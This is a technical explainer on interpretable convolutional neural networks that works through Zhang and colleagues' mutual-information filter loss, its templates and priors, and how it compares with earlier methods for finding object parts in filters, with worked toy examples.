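# Convolutional filters as unsupervised concepts: the mutual-information objective and what its filters represent

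## What does it mean to treat a convolutional filter as a concept?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, whose layers consist of small learned pattern detectors called filters. A trained CNN can identify the species of a bird in a photograph, but its filters are unlabelled, and it is hard to tell what any one of them responds to. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) proposed a variant with an extra training term based on mutual information, a quantity from information theory. The term pushes each filter near the top of the network to respond to a single object part, such as a head, although nobody marks heads in the training photographs. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes this network as one in which "convolutional filters act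 as unsupervised concepts".

### From a photograph to a feature map

AlexNet is a CNN from 2012 and one of the four designs that Zhang and colleagues later modified. A photograph of a bird on a branch, 227 pixels wide and 227 high, enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The layer places this block over the top left corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant. It then shifts the block four pixels at a time and repeats the calculation at each position, 55 across and 55 down.

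The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's feature map for that photograph. Its entry at position $(i,j)$ is

$$x_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k w_k\, p^{(ij)}_k\Big)$$

where $p^{(ij)}$ are the input numbers under the filter at that position, $w$ are the filter's weights and $b$ is the constant. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ part is the ReLU step (short for rectified linear unit), which turns every negative sum into zero. After it, a large entry means a strong match with the filter's pattern at that spot, and a zero means no match. People say that the filter "fires" or "activates" where the entry is large. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to beaks will respond to a beak anywhere in the picture.

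A convolutional layer is a bank of such filters working side by side, and the next layer's filters run over the resulting feature maps instead of over pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list the sizes for a network of this design. The first layer has 96 filters. By the fifth and last convolutional layer, the bird has become 256 feature maps of 13 × 13 numbers each. Further layers turn those numbers into one score per class. Training adjusts all the weights together so that the right class gets the highest score, and at no point does anyone assign a pattern to a filter. (Zhou and colleagues write "unit" and other researchers write "neuron"; in a convolutional layer both words usually refer to what is here a filter.)

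How much of the bird can one entry of a feature map depend on? The region of the input that can affect an entry is its receptive field, and it grows with depth, since each layer combines neighbouring entries of the layer below. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers form a single chain:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

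Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ shifts its filter. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, count as layers too. For AlexNet, the sum is 19 pixels after the first pooling layer, 163 after the last convolution and 195 after the pooling that follows it. In theory, a single number near the top of the network can therefore depend on most of the photograph.

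In practice, a filter's activation depends on a much smaller region. Zhou and colleagues covered an 11-pixel-wide patch of an image at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the filter's activation changed each time. After the last pooling layer, the region that affected the activation was about 70 pixels wide, averaged over the images that activated a filter most. That is roughly an eighth of the area of the theoretical field, which is 195 pixels wide. Luo, Li and colleagues explained the gap in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). A pixel's influence falls off in a bell shape from the centre of the field, so the outer pixels have little effect. For VGG-16, a deeper network that Zhang and colleagues also modified, *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) gives a width of about 104 pixels, compared with a theoretical 196.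 A patch 70 pixels wide in a 227-pixel photograph can hold a bird's head or one of its wings, so a top-layer filter could plausibly detect object parts.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers in this field use "concept" loosely. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that includes any abstraction, such as a colour or an idea, and then distinguish types of concept. A symbolic concept is one that a person defined beforehand, such as a beak for a network that identifies birds. An unsupervised concept is a group of similar samples that the network has learned to represent alike, such as a cluster of green birds, and it may not match anything people have a word for. For a filter, the useful sense of "concept" lies between these two: a pattern that a person could recognise across many images, such as a beak, regardless of who or what picked it out.

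A filter could stand for such a concept directly. Suppose that one filter's feature map for the bird photograph is zero everywhere except for a high value at row 4, column 9. We can read this map as a statement that there is a beak at that location, provided that the filter consistently fires on beaks across photographs and doesn't fire on anything else.

Zhou and colleagues tested something close to the first condition. For each filter, they showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that activated it most. The workers named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. A filter's precision was the share of regions that fit the theme. In each layer, around 60% of the filters had a precision above 75%. Early layers had more filters for colours and simple elements, and later layers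 had more for objects, although the network had been trained to classify scenes such as bedrooms, without object labels.

That is good evidence that filters can match human concepts without instruction, but the test is fairly lenient. A filter can pass with as many as 14 misfits among the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly, and the test leaves out weaker activations, which the rest of the network also uses. There is also no reason to expect a good match every time. Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of a face that have names are functional parts, and the parts most useful for recognition might be different.

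### Three kinds of label

"Unsupervised" is the most misleading word in the phrase. In machine learning it normally means training without any labels, and the interpretable CNN does use labels. To see which ones, it helps to look at what people have actually written down about a bird photograph. The standard collection is the one that Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph carries:

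- a class label, which is the species;
- part labels, which give the pixel location of 15 parts and record whether each is visible;
- concept labels, in the form of 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly has a certain colour.

Part labels and concept labels overlap, since most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of some part, and "beak" is itself a concept. Both take far more work to collect than class labels. Five crowd workers located every part in every photograph, and the dataset records the median of their answers. That makes about 884,000 separate judgements for the parts, plus about 3.7 million attribute values, compared with only 11,788 class labels. Few image collections have such detailed labels, so a method that depends on part labels can be used on few of them.

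An unsupervised concept, as applied to filters, is one that a network learns from class labels alone, without part labels or concept labels. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same images and classes as an ordinary CNN and used the marked parts only afterwards, to check what the filters represented. Their networks did have a little more supervision than class labels. For the experiments with a single animal category, they cropped each photograph to a hand-drawn bounding box around the animal, so the network did not have to find it first. They also started from networks already trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that its pictures overlap with ImageNet's, so these networks may already have been trained on some of the test pictures. Neither the cropping nor the earlier training shows a filter where a beak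 is, but both involve human help, so the claim to test is only that the filters learn concepts without part labels.

### Filters that respond to several things

Ordinary filters have trouble meeting the second condition, which is to stay inactive on everything else. Zhang and colleagues open with the example of a high-layer filter that fires on both a cat's head and its legs. For our bird, the equivalent would be a feature map with two bright spots, at the beak and the foot. If we know only that this filter was active, we can't tell which part was in the picture, so we can't say that the network recognised the sparrow by its beak.

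The cat example is an illustration, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues documented a real case in *Zoom In* (2020). In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle visual feature, they generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. They call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. If two neurons have five meanings each, a single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which no one can examine separately.

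Researchers disagree about how common it is for a filter to represent more than one pattern. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), Zhang and Zhu write that a filter in a high layer "usually represents a mixture of patterns", such as the head and the tail of an object. Olah and colleagues, who estimate that they have spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons, believe that the typical neuron is understandable, or if not, that some combination of neurons is. (Whether a concept might belong to a combination of filters rather than a single one is a separate dispute.) The figure of 60% from Zhou and colleagues does not settle the matter, because a filter can pass their test on the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly and still fire on a second part in others. It seems safe to say that mixed filters are common enough to make a filter-by-filter reading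 of an ordinary network unreliable, and that ordinary training does not discourage them, since it rewards correct classification regardless of whether each filter represents a single pattern.

### Entropy and mutual information

To discourage mixed filters in training, one needs a number that measures how mixed a filter is. Information theory offers candidates, and Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, set out the definitions. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $A$ is

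$$H(A) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{1}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$. It measures how uncertain $A$ is on average. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit; a coin with heads on both sides has zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains, on average, once $B$ is known:

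$$H(A \mid B) = \sum_b p(b) \sum_a p(a \mid b) \log \frac{1}{p(a \mid b)}$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two, that is, how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

It is zero when $A$ and $B$ are independent, it is never larger than the entropy of either, and it comes out the same if they swap places. For a small example, let $A$ be the roll of a fair die and $B$ whether the roll is even or odd:

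$H(A) = \log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Three faces remain possible once $B$ is known, so $H(A \mid B) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits and $I(A;B) = 2.58 - 1.58 = 1$ bit.

Feature maps contain real numbers rather than discrete outcomes like die faces. The entropy of continuous values can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. Pinkard and Waller note that mutual information has neither problem.

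A filter with more mutual information can be a less clean concept, as a toy calculation shows. If a patch of a photograph shows a beak, a foot, a wing or a tail, each with probability one quarter, the uncertainty about the part is 2 bits. A clean filter fires only on beaks. When it fires, the part is certain, and when it does not, three candidates remain. The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 1.19$ bits, so firing and part share about 0.81 bits. A mixed filter fires on both beaks and feet. Whether or not it fires, two candidates remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so its mutual information is 1 bit, more than the clean filter's.

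Whether maximising mutual information produces one-part filters depends mostly on which two quantities the information is between. Zhang and colleagues chose a filter's feature maps and a set of ideal maps with a single peak each. Their filter loss, an extra term in training, is minus the mutual information between these. They wanted to know whether a CNN could come to have readable filters "without any additional human supervision". In the bird example, the question is whether training can make a filter fire only at one part of one kind of object when no one has told the network where the parts are.

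## Which early methods found object parts in filters without part labels?

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers mostly looked for object parts in networks already trained to classify images, without changing those networks. Zhang and Zhu treat training a network to have interpretable filters from the start as a separate problem. They considered it harder and knew of only a few attempts by early 2018. Researchers also disagreed about whether to look for a part in a single filter or in a group of filters.

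### Searching for single filters

Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether a network trained on ImageNet already contains detectors for the parts of a bird. They took the 256 filters at the top of an AlexNet-style network and did not train it any further. For each filter and photograph, they computed how strongly the filter's total activation depends on each pixel. The centre of the most prominent cluster of influential pixels served as the filter's position. If $\mu_i^k$ is the position of filter $k$ in photograph $i$, and $z_i$ is the labelled position of the beak, then the filter for beaks is

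$$\hat k = \arg\min_k \sum_i \lVert \mu_i^k - z_i \rVert^2$$

This picks the filter whose positions are closest to the labelled beaks overall. It is also the maximum-likelihood choice if the errors follow a bell curve. A concept here is a part that people have labelled, so the search needs part labels even though training the network did not.

On the Caltech birds, with the bounding box given, the chosen filters missed the labelled positions by an average of 16% of the box's diagonal, compared with 18% for an earlier method that copied part positions from similar training photographs. But only five filters covered all 15 parts. One was the best match for the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape, breast and both eyes, so it is more of a head detector than a detector for any one part. The search also always returns a best filter, even a poor one, and the one for tails was off by 33%. With a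 network trained only on the bird photographs, the average error rose to 36%, which suggests that the good filters came from training on ImageNet's much larger collection.

Simon and colleagues also tried to avoid using part labels. They kept the filters whose positions fell inside or near the bird's bounding box and gave a species classifier close-up patches from those positions. Accuracy was 53.75%, compared with 41.6% from the whole photograph alone and about 60% when part labels guided the choice. These filters evidently fire on birds, but the selection doesn't require each one to fire on one part of a bird.

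Zhou and colleagues, working at the same time, relied on human judgement rather than optimisation to find concepts. They counted as a concept whatever theme crowd workers recognised in a filter's 60 strongest regions. In the top layer of their scene network, 115 of the 256 filters did not detect objects. Among the others, 15 detected buildings and six detected lamps, with each of the six detecting a particular type. Network Dissection later replaced the workers' judgement with a score for overlap with labelled regions.

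The number of filters for an object correlated more strongly with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Training on classes therefore seems to produce detectors for whatever helps to separate the classes. A bird's foot may get no filter of its own if feet don't help to distinguish species.

A year later, Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, found a way to choose filters from class labels alone, without boxes. In photographs of sparrows from the side, a beak filter and a tail filter will fire at roughly the same distance and direction from each other. A filter that responds to leaves will fire all over the place. So they looked for a set of filters, a "constellation", whose positions keep steady offsets from a common centre:

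$$\min \sum_i \sum_p \sum_v s_{i,v}\, b_{v,p}\, h_{i,p}\, \lVert \mu_{i,p} - a_i - d_{v,p} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_{i,p}$ is the position of filter $p$ in photograph $i$, $a_i$ is the unknown centre of the bird, and $d_{v,p}$ is the filter's usual offset from that centre in view $v$, such as the side view. The other three symbols each take the value 0 or 1. They indicate which view the photograph shows ($s$), whether the filter belongs to that view's constellation ($b$), and whether the filter fired ($h$). The algorithm starts with the image centre as its estimate of $a_i$ and a random choice of filters, then improves one set of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed. In most experiments, each class had five views with ten filters each.

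Simon and Rodner tested the result on species recognition, again using patches from the chosen positions. With VGG-19, a deeper network than AlexNet, accuracy on the Caltech birds rose from 71.94% without patches to 81.01%. However, patches from randomly chosen filters already gave 79.44%, so most of the gain did not depend on how the filters were chosen. The choice mattered more with AlexNet, where accuracy was 52.2% without patches, 60.3% with random filters and 68.5% with the constellation. These results are only indirect evidence about parts, since a filter can help identify a species without matching anything a person would call a part. Simon and Rodner acknowledge that assuming one filter corresponds to one part is a limitation, and suggest combining filters.

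### Groups of filters

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, sorted the filters of a middle layer into three groups by the similarity of their weights and used each group as a part detector. In a network for birds, one group responded mainly to heads and another to bodies.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, went further and gave up filters as the unit. Their hypothesis was that a part corresponds to a pattern of activity across many filters. At any one position in a layer of VGG-16, there are 512 activations, one per filter. Together they form a vector, and the vectors at two wheels might be similar even if no single filter fires on wheels only. Wang and colleagues collected such vectors from images of one class at a time, such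 as cars, scaled them to the same length, and grouped them with the K-means algorithm. It looks for cluster centres $c_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \min_k \lVert p_n - c_k \rVert^2$$

where $p_n$ is one of the vectors. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. After merging similar clusters, Wang and colleagues had 176 for cars. They called each cluster a "visual concept". Finding them took no part labels, but it did take the object's class and a bounding box for cropping.

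To test the clusters, Wang and colleagues used seven kinds of labelled point on cars, such as wheels and headlights. For each kind, they found the cluster and the single filter that detected it best. They scored detection by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best clusters averaged 0.45 and the best filters 0.38, while a classifier trained on the labelled points reached 0.58. On a new set of labels for 35 car parts, the clusters scored 0.53 and the filters 0.36. They also judged by eye that the image patches looked alike for roughly 70% of clusters and about 30% of filters.

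This comparison is in one respect generous to filters, because there were 512 to choose from and only 176 clusters. In another respect it favours clusters. They came from car images only, whereas the filters had to serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so part of the advantage may come from specialisation rather than from grouping. Nor were the clusters pure. Many responded to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as side windows and front windows, and some responded to background such as sky or railway tracks. Still, "window" is a much more natural concept than the mixture of cat faces and car fronts that Olah and colleagues found in a single neuron. (Net2Vec later compared single filters with combinations using labelled concepts.)

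### Changing the training

All of these methods take the filters as they come. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, changed the training instead. They thought of a concept as a prototype together with its variations, such as an apple seen from different angles, and wanted each neuron to specialise in one variation. To achieve this, they divided the neurons of a layer into groups and made the members of a group compete. If neuron $i$ in a group receives the input $z_i$, its output is

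$$h_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole group. In a group of two with inputs 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.79 and 0.11. The remaining 0.11 is the probability that neither neuron is active, which the 1 in the denominator allows for. A strong neuron thus suppresses the rest of its group, and during training each neuron comes to respond to different images.

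The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 sub-classes, grouped into 20 super-classes of five. Training used only the super-class labels. The network's second-to-last layer had 100 neurons in 20 groups of five, and the strongest neuron in each group determined the score of one super-class. After training, Li and colleagues named each neuron after the sub-class whose images most often made it the strongest in its group. The neurons identified the right sub-class for 43.96% of test images. Chance was 20%, because the test compared only the five neurons of the correct super-class. The same network without competition reached 22.47%.

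This is good evidence that a change in training can produce concepts nobody labelled. But the network got a strong hint, since the size of each group matched the known number of sub-classes. The concepts were also kinds of object, not parts, and each neuron gave one number for the whole image, so it could not indicate where anything was. In another network, whose first layer did have convolutional filters, competition in that layer produced pairs such as a vertical and a horizontal edge, which are far simpler than object parts such as beaks.

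### Splitting one filter into several patterns

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) returned to trained networks, but assumed that a high-layer filter usually mixes several parts. If a filter fired on both the head and the neck of a horse, they counted two concepts and gave each its own node in a graph. In a longer version of the work, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) criticised most earlier searches for assuming one concept per filter.

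How can the algorithm tell a part from noise without part labels? It relies on steady positions, as Simon and Rodner did, but compares each peak in a feature map with patterns in the layer above. An ear should appear at a fairly constant offset from a face. The algorithm treats the activation at each position as a number of points at that position, so a feature map becomes a cloud of points, and it fits a mixture of bell curves to the cloud:

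$$P(X) = \prod_x \Big[ \sum_V P(V)\, P(p_x \mid V) \Big]^{F(x)}$$

Here, $F(x)$ is the number of points at position $p_x$, and $V$ runs over the filter's nodes, plus a dummy node that absorbs noise. The term $P(p_x \mid V)$ is large near node $V$'s expected position, given where the algorithm has found 15 related nodes in the layer above. The algorithm begins with the top layer, where each node simply has a usual position in the image, and works downwards. In each layer, it repeatedly estimates which node each point belongs to and shifts the nodes to fit better. For VGG-16, every filter gets 20 or 40 nodes. The labels are an object class and bounding boxes, which Zhang and colleagues used to crop the images and fine-tune the network.

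Their main measure was location instability, the standard deviation across images of the distance between a detected position and a labelled landmark. They divided each distance by the image's diagonal and averaged the results over the head, back and tail. A detector that always finds the same part should score low. On birds, the nodes for VGG-16 scored 0.0638, compared with 0.1398 for ordinary filters. The nodes also did better in the three other networks tested.

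These figures probably make the graph look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared the 500 top-scoring nodes with the 500 most active filters, but they chose the nodes from about 61,000 and the filters from only a few thousand. More importantly, a node's detected position depends partly on its expected position. In photographs cropped to the bird, even a poor detector would look stable if it stayed near its usual place.

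A second test, finding heads in new images after seeing three labelled examples, is more convincing because it measures whether the position is right. On the Caltech birds, the graph's normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the 2014 method of Simon and colleagues. A similar method that used part labels to pick its patterns did no better than the graph, at 0.092. On cows from another collection, however, the 2014 method had a lower error than the graph, 0.220 compared with 0.258.

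Even a perfect graph would not separate the parts inside the network. Its nodes give people a clearer description of a filter, but the next layer still receives the original feature map, which combines activations for the head and the neck.

### Distances and likelihoods

None of these methods has an information-theoretic objective for finding concepts. The two methods by Simon and Rodner minimise squared distances between positions, and Wang and colleagues minimise squared distances between activation vectors. Xiao and colleagues group filters by how similar their weights are. The explanatory graph maximises a likelihood. Li and colleagues derived their competition from a probability model, but they built it into the network as an activation function and added no term that measures information. Zhou and colleagues had no objective beyond ordinary classification.

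Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy between the data and the model, which connects it to information theory. But in the explanatory graph, likelihood measures how well a set of bell curves fits the activations, not how much a feature map reduces the uncertainty about where a part is. The interpretable CNN appeared in the same year, and its three authors had all worked on the explanatory graph. It keeps the single filter as the unit and uses mutual information during training to discourage mixtures, so there should be less to separate afterwards.

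## What does the interpretable CNN's information loss reward?

Zhang and colleagues' filter loss uses ideal feature maps, which they call templates. Because they had no part annotations, they had to fix the set of templates in advance. The loss is low when each feature map clearly fits one template and the maps together cover many templates. This is close to, but not the same as, requiring each filter to represent one part.

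### The templates

A part could be in any cell of an $n \times n$ feature map, so there are $n^2$ positive templates, one per cell. The template for cell $\mu$ is itself an $n \times n$ grid, with entries

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\; -1\Big)$$

where $d$ is the L1 distance from cell $(i,j)$ to $\mu$, meaning the number of horizontal plus vertical steps between them. The constant $\beta$ controls how steeply the template falls away from its peak, and $\tau$ sets the overall scale. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5/n^2$. One further template, the negative one, has $-\tau$ in every cell and stands for an image without the part.

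In VGG-16, the top feature maps have $n = 14$. Measured in units of $\tau$, a template is then 1 at its peak and drops by $2/7$ with each step: 0.71, 0.43, 0.14, −0.14 and so on, down to −1 at seven steps, where it stays. It is positive up to three steps from the peak. There is one cell at distance 0, and there are 4, 8 and 12 cells at distances 1, 2 and 3. An interior template is therefore positive on a diamond of 25 cells out of 196. From tip to tip the diamond measures seven cells, half the width of the map. (Near the border some of it falls outside, and a template that peaks in a corner has only 10 positive cells.)

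The diamond builds in an assumption about the shape of parts. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) note that the interpretable CNN's filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". Quanshi Zhang, who invented the interpretable CNN, co-authored both papers and so accepts this limitation. A bird's head fits a diamond well, but an outstretched wing or a long tail fits badly. *PDiscoFormer* (2024), a later method for finding parts, explicitly makes no assumption about their shape.

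The diamond's size also affects whether a filter represents one part or two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the left and right eyes may end up with separate filters because their surroundings are mirror images. But if the eyes are only two cells apart, both lie inside one diamond. A map with a peak on each eye then fits the template better than a map with a single peak of the same height, so the templates don't push the filter to respond to only one eye.

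### From fit to probability

The score for how well a feature map $x$ fits a template $T$ is the sum of their cell-by-cell products. Suppose that a filter's activation is $a$ at the beak, in row 4 and column 9, and zero elsewhere. Its score against the template for that cell is $a\tau$. If the filter also fires equally strongly on the foot, in row 12 and column 8, the score falls to $a\tau - a\tau = 0$, because the foot is nine steps away, where the template is $-\tau$. A blank map also scores 0. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the work, explains that this is why the template's lowest value is negative. If the lowest value were zero, the second peak would not lower the score.

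The penalty applies to any second peak that is far enough from the first, whatever causes it. In a photograph of two sparrows, a perfect beak detector has two peaks and gets a bad score. The journal version therefore assumes that each image contains a single object. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a shape that repeats across an object is more likely to be a texture or a colour than a part. This assumption is reasonable for feathers but less so for a cow's four legs.

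The next step turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big), \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x' \in \mathbf{X}} \exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x'_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big)$$

Here, $\mathbf{X}$ is the set of the filter's feature maps on all training images, and $p(x \mid T)$ is the probability of each map $x$ given the part's position. For example, if the part is at row 4, column 9, maps with a strong peak there get most of the probability.

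(Zhang and colleagues write the score as the trace of a matrix product, which strictly pairs $x_{ij}$ with $t_{ji}$. Flipping a template in this way gives the template for the cell with row and column exchanged. The set of templates stays the same, and so does the mutual information.)

The exponential form comes from older statistical models of images. *Learning FRAME Models Using CNN Filters* (2015), for example, gives an image a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of filter activations, multiplied by a white-noise distribution. That model learns its weights from training and assigns probabilities to all possible images, whereas the filter loss uses the fixed templates as weights and assigns probabilities only to the training maps. $Z_T$ is therefore a plain sum with one term per image, which avoids the complications of entropy for continuous values. Because of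 this sum, a map's probability also depends on the filter's output for every other image.

### The prior and the loss

The last ingredient is a prior probability for each template. Zhang and colleagues give each positive template $\alpha/n^2$ and the negative template $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$. Substituting this value gives

$$p(T_\mu) = \frac{\alpha}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n^2+1}, \qquad p(T^-) = 1-\alpha = \frac{1}{n^2+1}$$

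so the prior is uniform over all $n^2+1$ templates. The overall probability of a map is $p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$, and the filter loss is minus the mutual information:

$$\text{Loss} = -I(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T)\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

The information is at most the entropy of this prior, $\log(n^2+1)$. For $n = 14$ there are 197 templates, so the limit is 7.62 bits, or 5.28 nats. The information would reach this limit only if every map fit exactly one template and the peaks covered all 196 cells.

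In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues describe the same loss as the mutual information between the feature map and the location of the part. This wording is a little generous, because the formula contains no real part locations. They note that the prior could be calculated from real locations if part labels were available, but that without labels it has to be a constant. This constant prior assigns the same probability to a beak in the corner of the image as to one in the middle. It also assigns a probability of 1 in 197 to the part being absent, even if most of the training images show other animals.

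### Presence and location

The loss becomes easier to interpret after splitting it up. Start from $I(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T}) = H(\mathbf{T}) - H(\mathbf{T} \mid \mathbf{X})$. The uncertainty about the template, given a map, has two components: whether the part is there at all, and if so, where. Let $\mathbf{T}^+$ stand for all the positive templates together. For any one positive template,

$$p(T_\mu \mid x) = p(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)\;\tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)$$

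where $\tilde p$ is the probability of location $\mu$ given that the part is present. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the entropy separates into two terms:

$$\text{Loss} = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\{T^-,\mathbf{T}^+\} \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+,x)\,H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)$$

$$H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x) = -\sum_\mu \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)\log \tilde p(T_\mu \mid x)$$

The first term is constant because the prior is fixed. The second is small if each map is clearly either peaked or blank. Zhang and colleagues call it the inter-category entropy, since a filter should be active on one category and inactive on the rest. The third is small if the peak's location is clear in each map that has one.

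The conference paper by Zhang and colleagues and its journal version both omit the minus sign in the location entropy. As printed, the formula would reward filters for spreading their activations across the map. This must be a misprint, because the earlier steps of the derivation require the minus sign and the accompanying text describes low entropy as the goal.

The two entropies have very unequal weights, which the papers do not discuss. With $n = 14$, the prior probability that the part is present is 196/197, so the uncertainty about its presence is only 0.046 bits. Uncertainty about its location accounts for the other 7.58 bits. By the formula alone, staying inactive on images of other categories can contribute at most 0.6% of the maximum information. Training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because the algorithm uses class labels to decide which images a filter should match to the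 negative template.

The formula also contains no class labels. The category term is just as low for a filter that is active only on half the sparrows and half the cats as for one that is active only on sparrows. The connection to categories comes from the training procedure, which gives each filter a target category, and from the journal version's assumption that different categories do not share parts.

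### A toy case

A map with only two cells, left and right, is small enough to work through by hand. There are three templates ("left", "right" and "absent"), each with a prior of one third. There are also three training images, and the first two contain the part. The positive templates are $\tau$ at their peak and $-\tau/2$ in the other cell. Where the filter fires, its activation is $a$, and $a\tau$ is very large.

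Suppose the filter fires in the left cell on image 1, in the right cell on image 2 and nowhere on image 3. The three maps score $a\tau$, $-a\tau/2$ and 0 against the "left" template. After exponentiation the first is far larger than the others, so $p(\text{map 1} \mid \text{left})$ is practically 1. Likewise, $p(\text{map 2} \mid \text{right})$ is practically 1. The scores against the "absent" template are $-a\tau$, $-a\tau$ and 0, so $p(\text{map 3} \mid \text{absent})$ is also practically 1. Each map therefore identifies its template, and the mutual information is at its maximum of $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits.

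If the filter fires in both cells on images 1 and 2, the scores against both "left" and "right" are $a\tau/2$, $a\tau/2$ and 0. Either map shows that the part is present but leaves left and right equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The two maps have a combined probability of $2/3$, so the information falls to $1.585 - 0.667 = 0.918$ bits.

If all three maps are identical, every template gives each of them a probability of one third, so the information is 0 even if the map has a perfectly sharp peak.

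| Image 1 (part) | Image 2 (part) | Image 3 (no part) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| peak left | peak right | blank | 1.585 bits |
| peaks left and right | peaks left and right | blank | 0.918 bits |
| peak left | peak left | blank | 0.918 bits |
| peak left | peak left | peak left | 0 bits |

The penalty for double peaks is larger if the other cell has the value $-\tau$, as it does in the real templates when the peaks are at least seven steps apart. The two activations then cancel exactly, as they did for the beak and the foot. Neither "left" nor "right" can distinguish the double-peaked maps from the blank one, and the information drops to 0.379 bits.

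The third row is more surprising. Its filter behaves as a part detector should, with one clean peak when the part is present and a blank map when it is absent, yet it scores no better than the filter with double peaks. This is because the uniform prior assigns a third of the probability to a part on the right, but no map has a peak there. A blank map is the closest match to "right" as well as the correct match to "absent", so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between them. The loss thus rewards filters for having peaks in many different places across the training set.

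The loss also rewards large activations. The figures in the table hold only when $a\tau$ is very large. With the clean pattern from the first row, the information is 0.24 bits at $a\tau = 1$ and 1.50 bits at $a\tau = 5$. A filter can therefore reduce its loss by activating more strongly in the same places. Since $\tau$ is about 0.0026 for $n = 14$, an isolated peak has to reach 392 for $a\tau$ to equal 1.

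The activations that Zhang and colleagues report in the journal version fit this. They trained VGG-16 to classify several kinds of animal, with a separate yes-or-no output for each. On images of a filter's target category, the highest activation averaged 948.9 with the filter loss and 40.5 without it. In a 14 × 14 map, isolated peaks of those heights would score about 2.4 and 0.1. In VGG-S, another modified network, the average rose only from 18.9 to 32.1. Some of the drop in the loss during training may therefore come from stronger activations rather than cleaner ones.

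### The same part in every image?

A more basic problem, also visible in the toy case, is that the measure can score a filter that mixes two parts higher than one that always detects the head. This is an analysis of the formula, not a published finding. Suppose that images 1 and 2 both show a cat with its head in the left cell and its legs in the right cell. A filter that fires on the head in both images produces the maps in the third row of the table, for 0.918 bits. A filter that fires on the head in image 1 and on the legs in image 2 produces the maps in the first row, for 1.585 bits. If the second cat faces the other way, with its head on the right, the consistent filter gets 1.585 bits and the mixed one gets 0.918.

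The score depends on the positions of the peaks and not on the image content underneath them, because the loss is a function of the feature maps alone. Shuffling the maps among the training images, so that each image had another image's map, would not change the loss.

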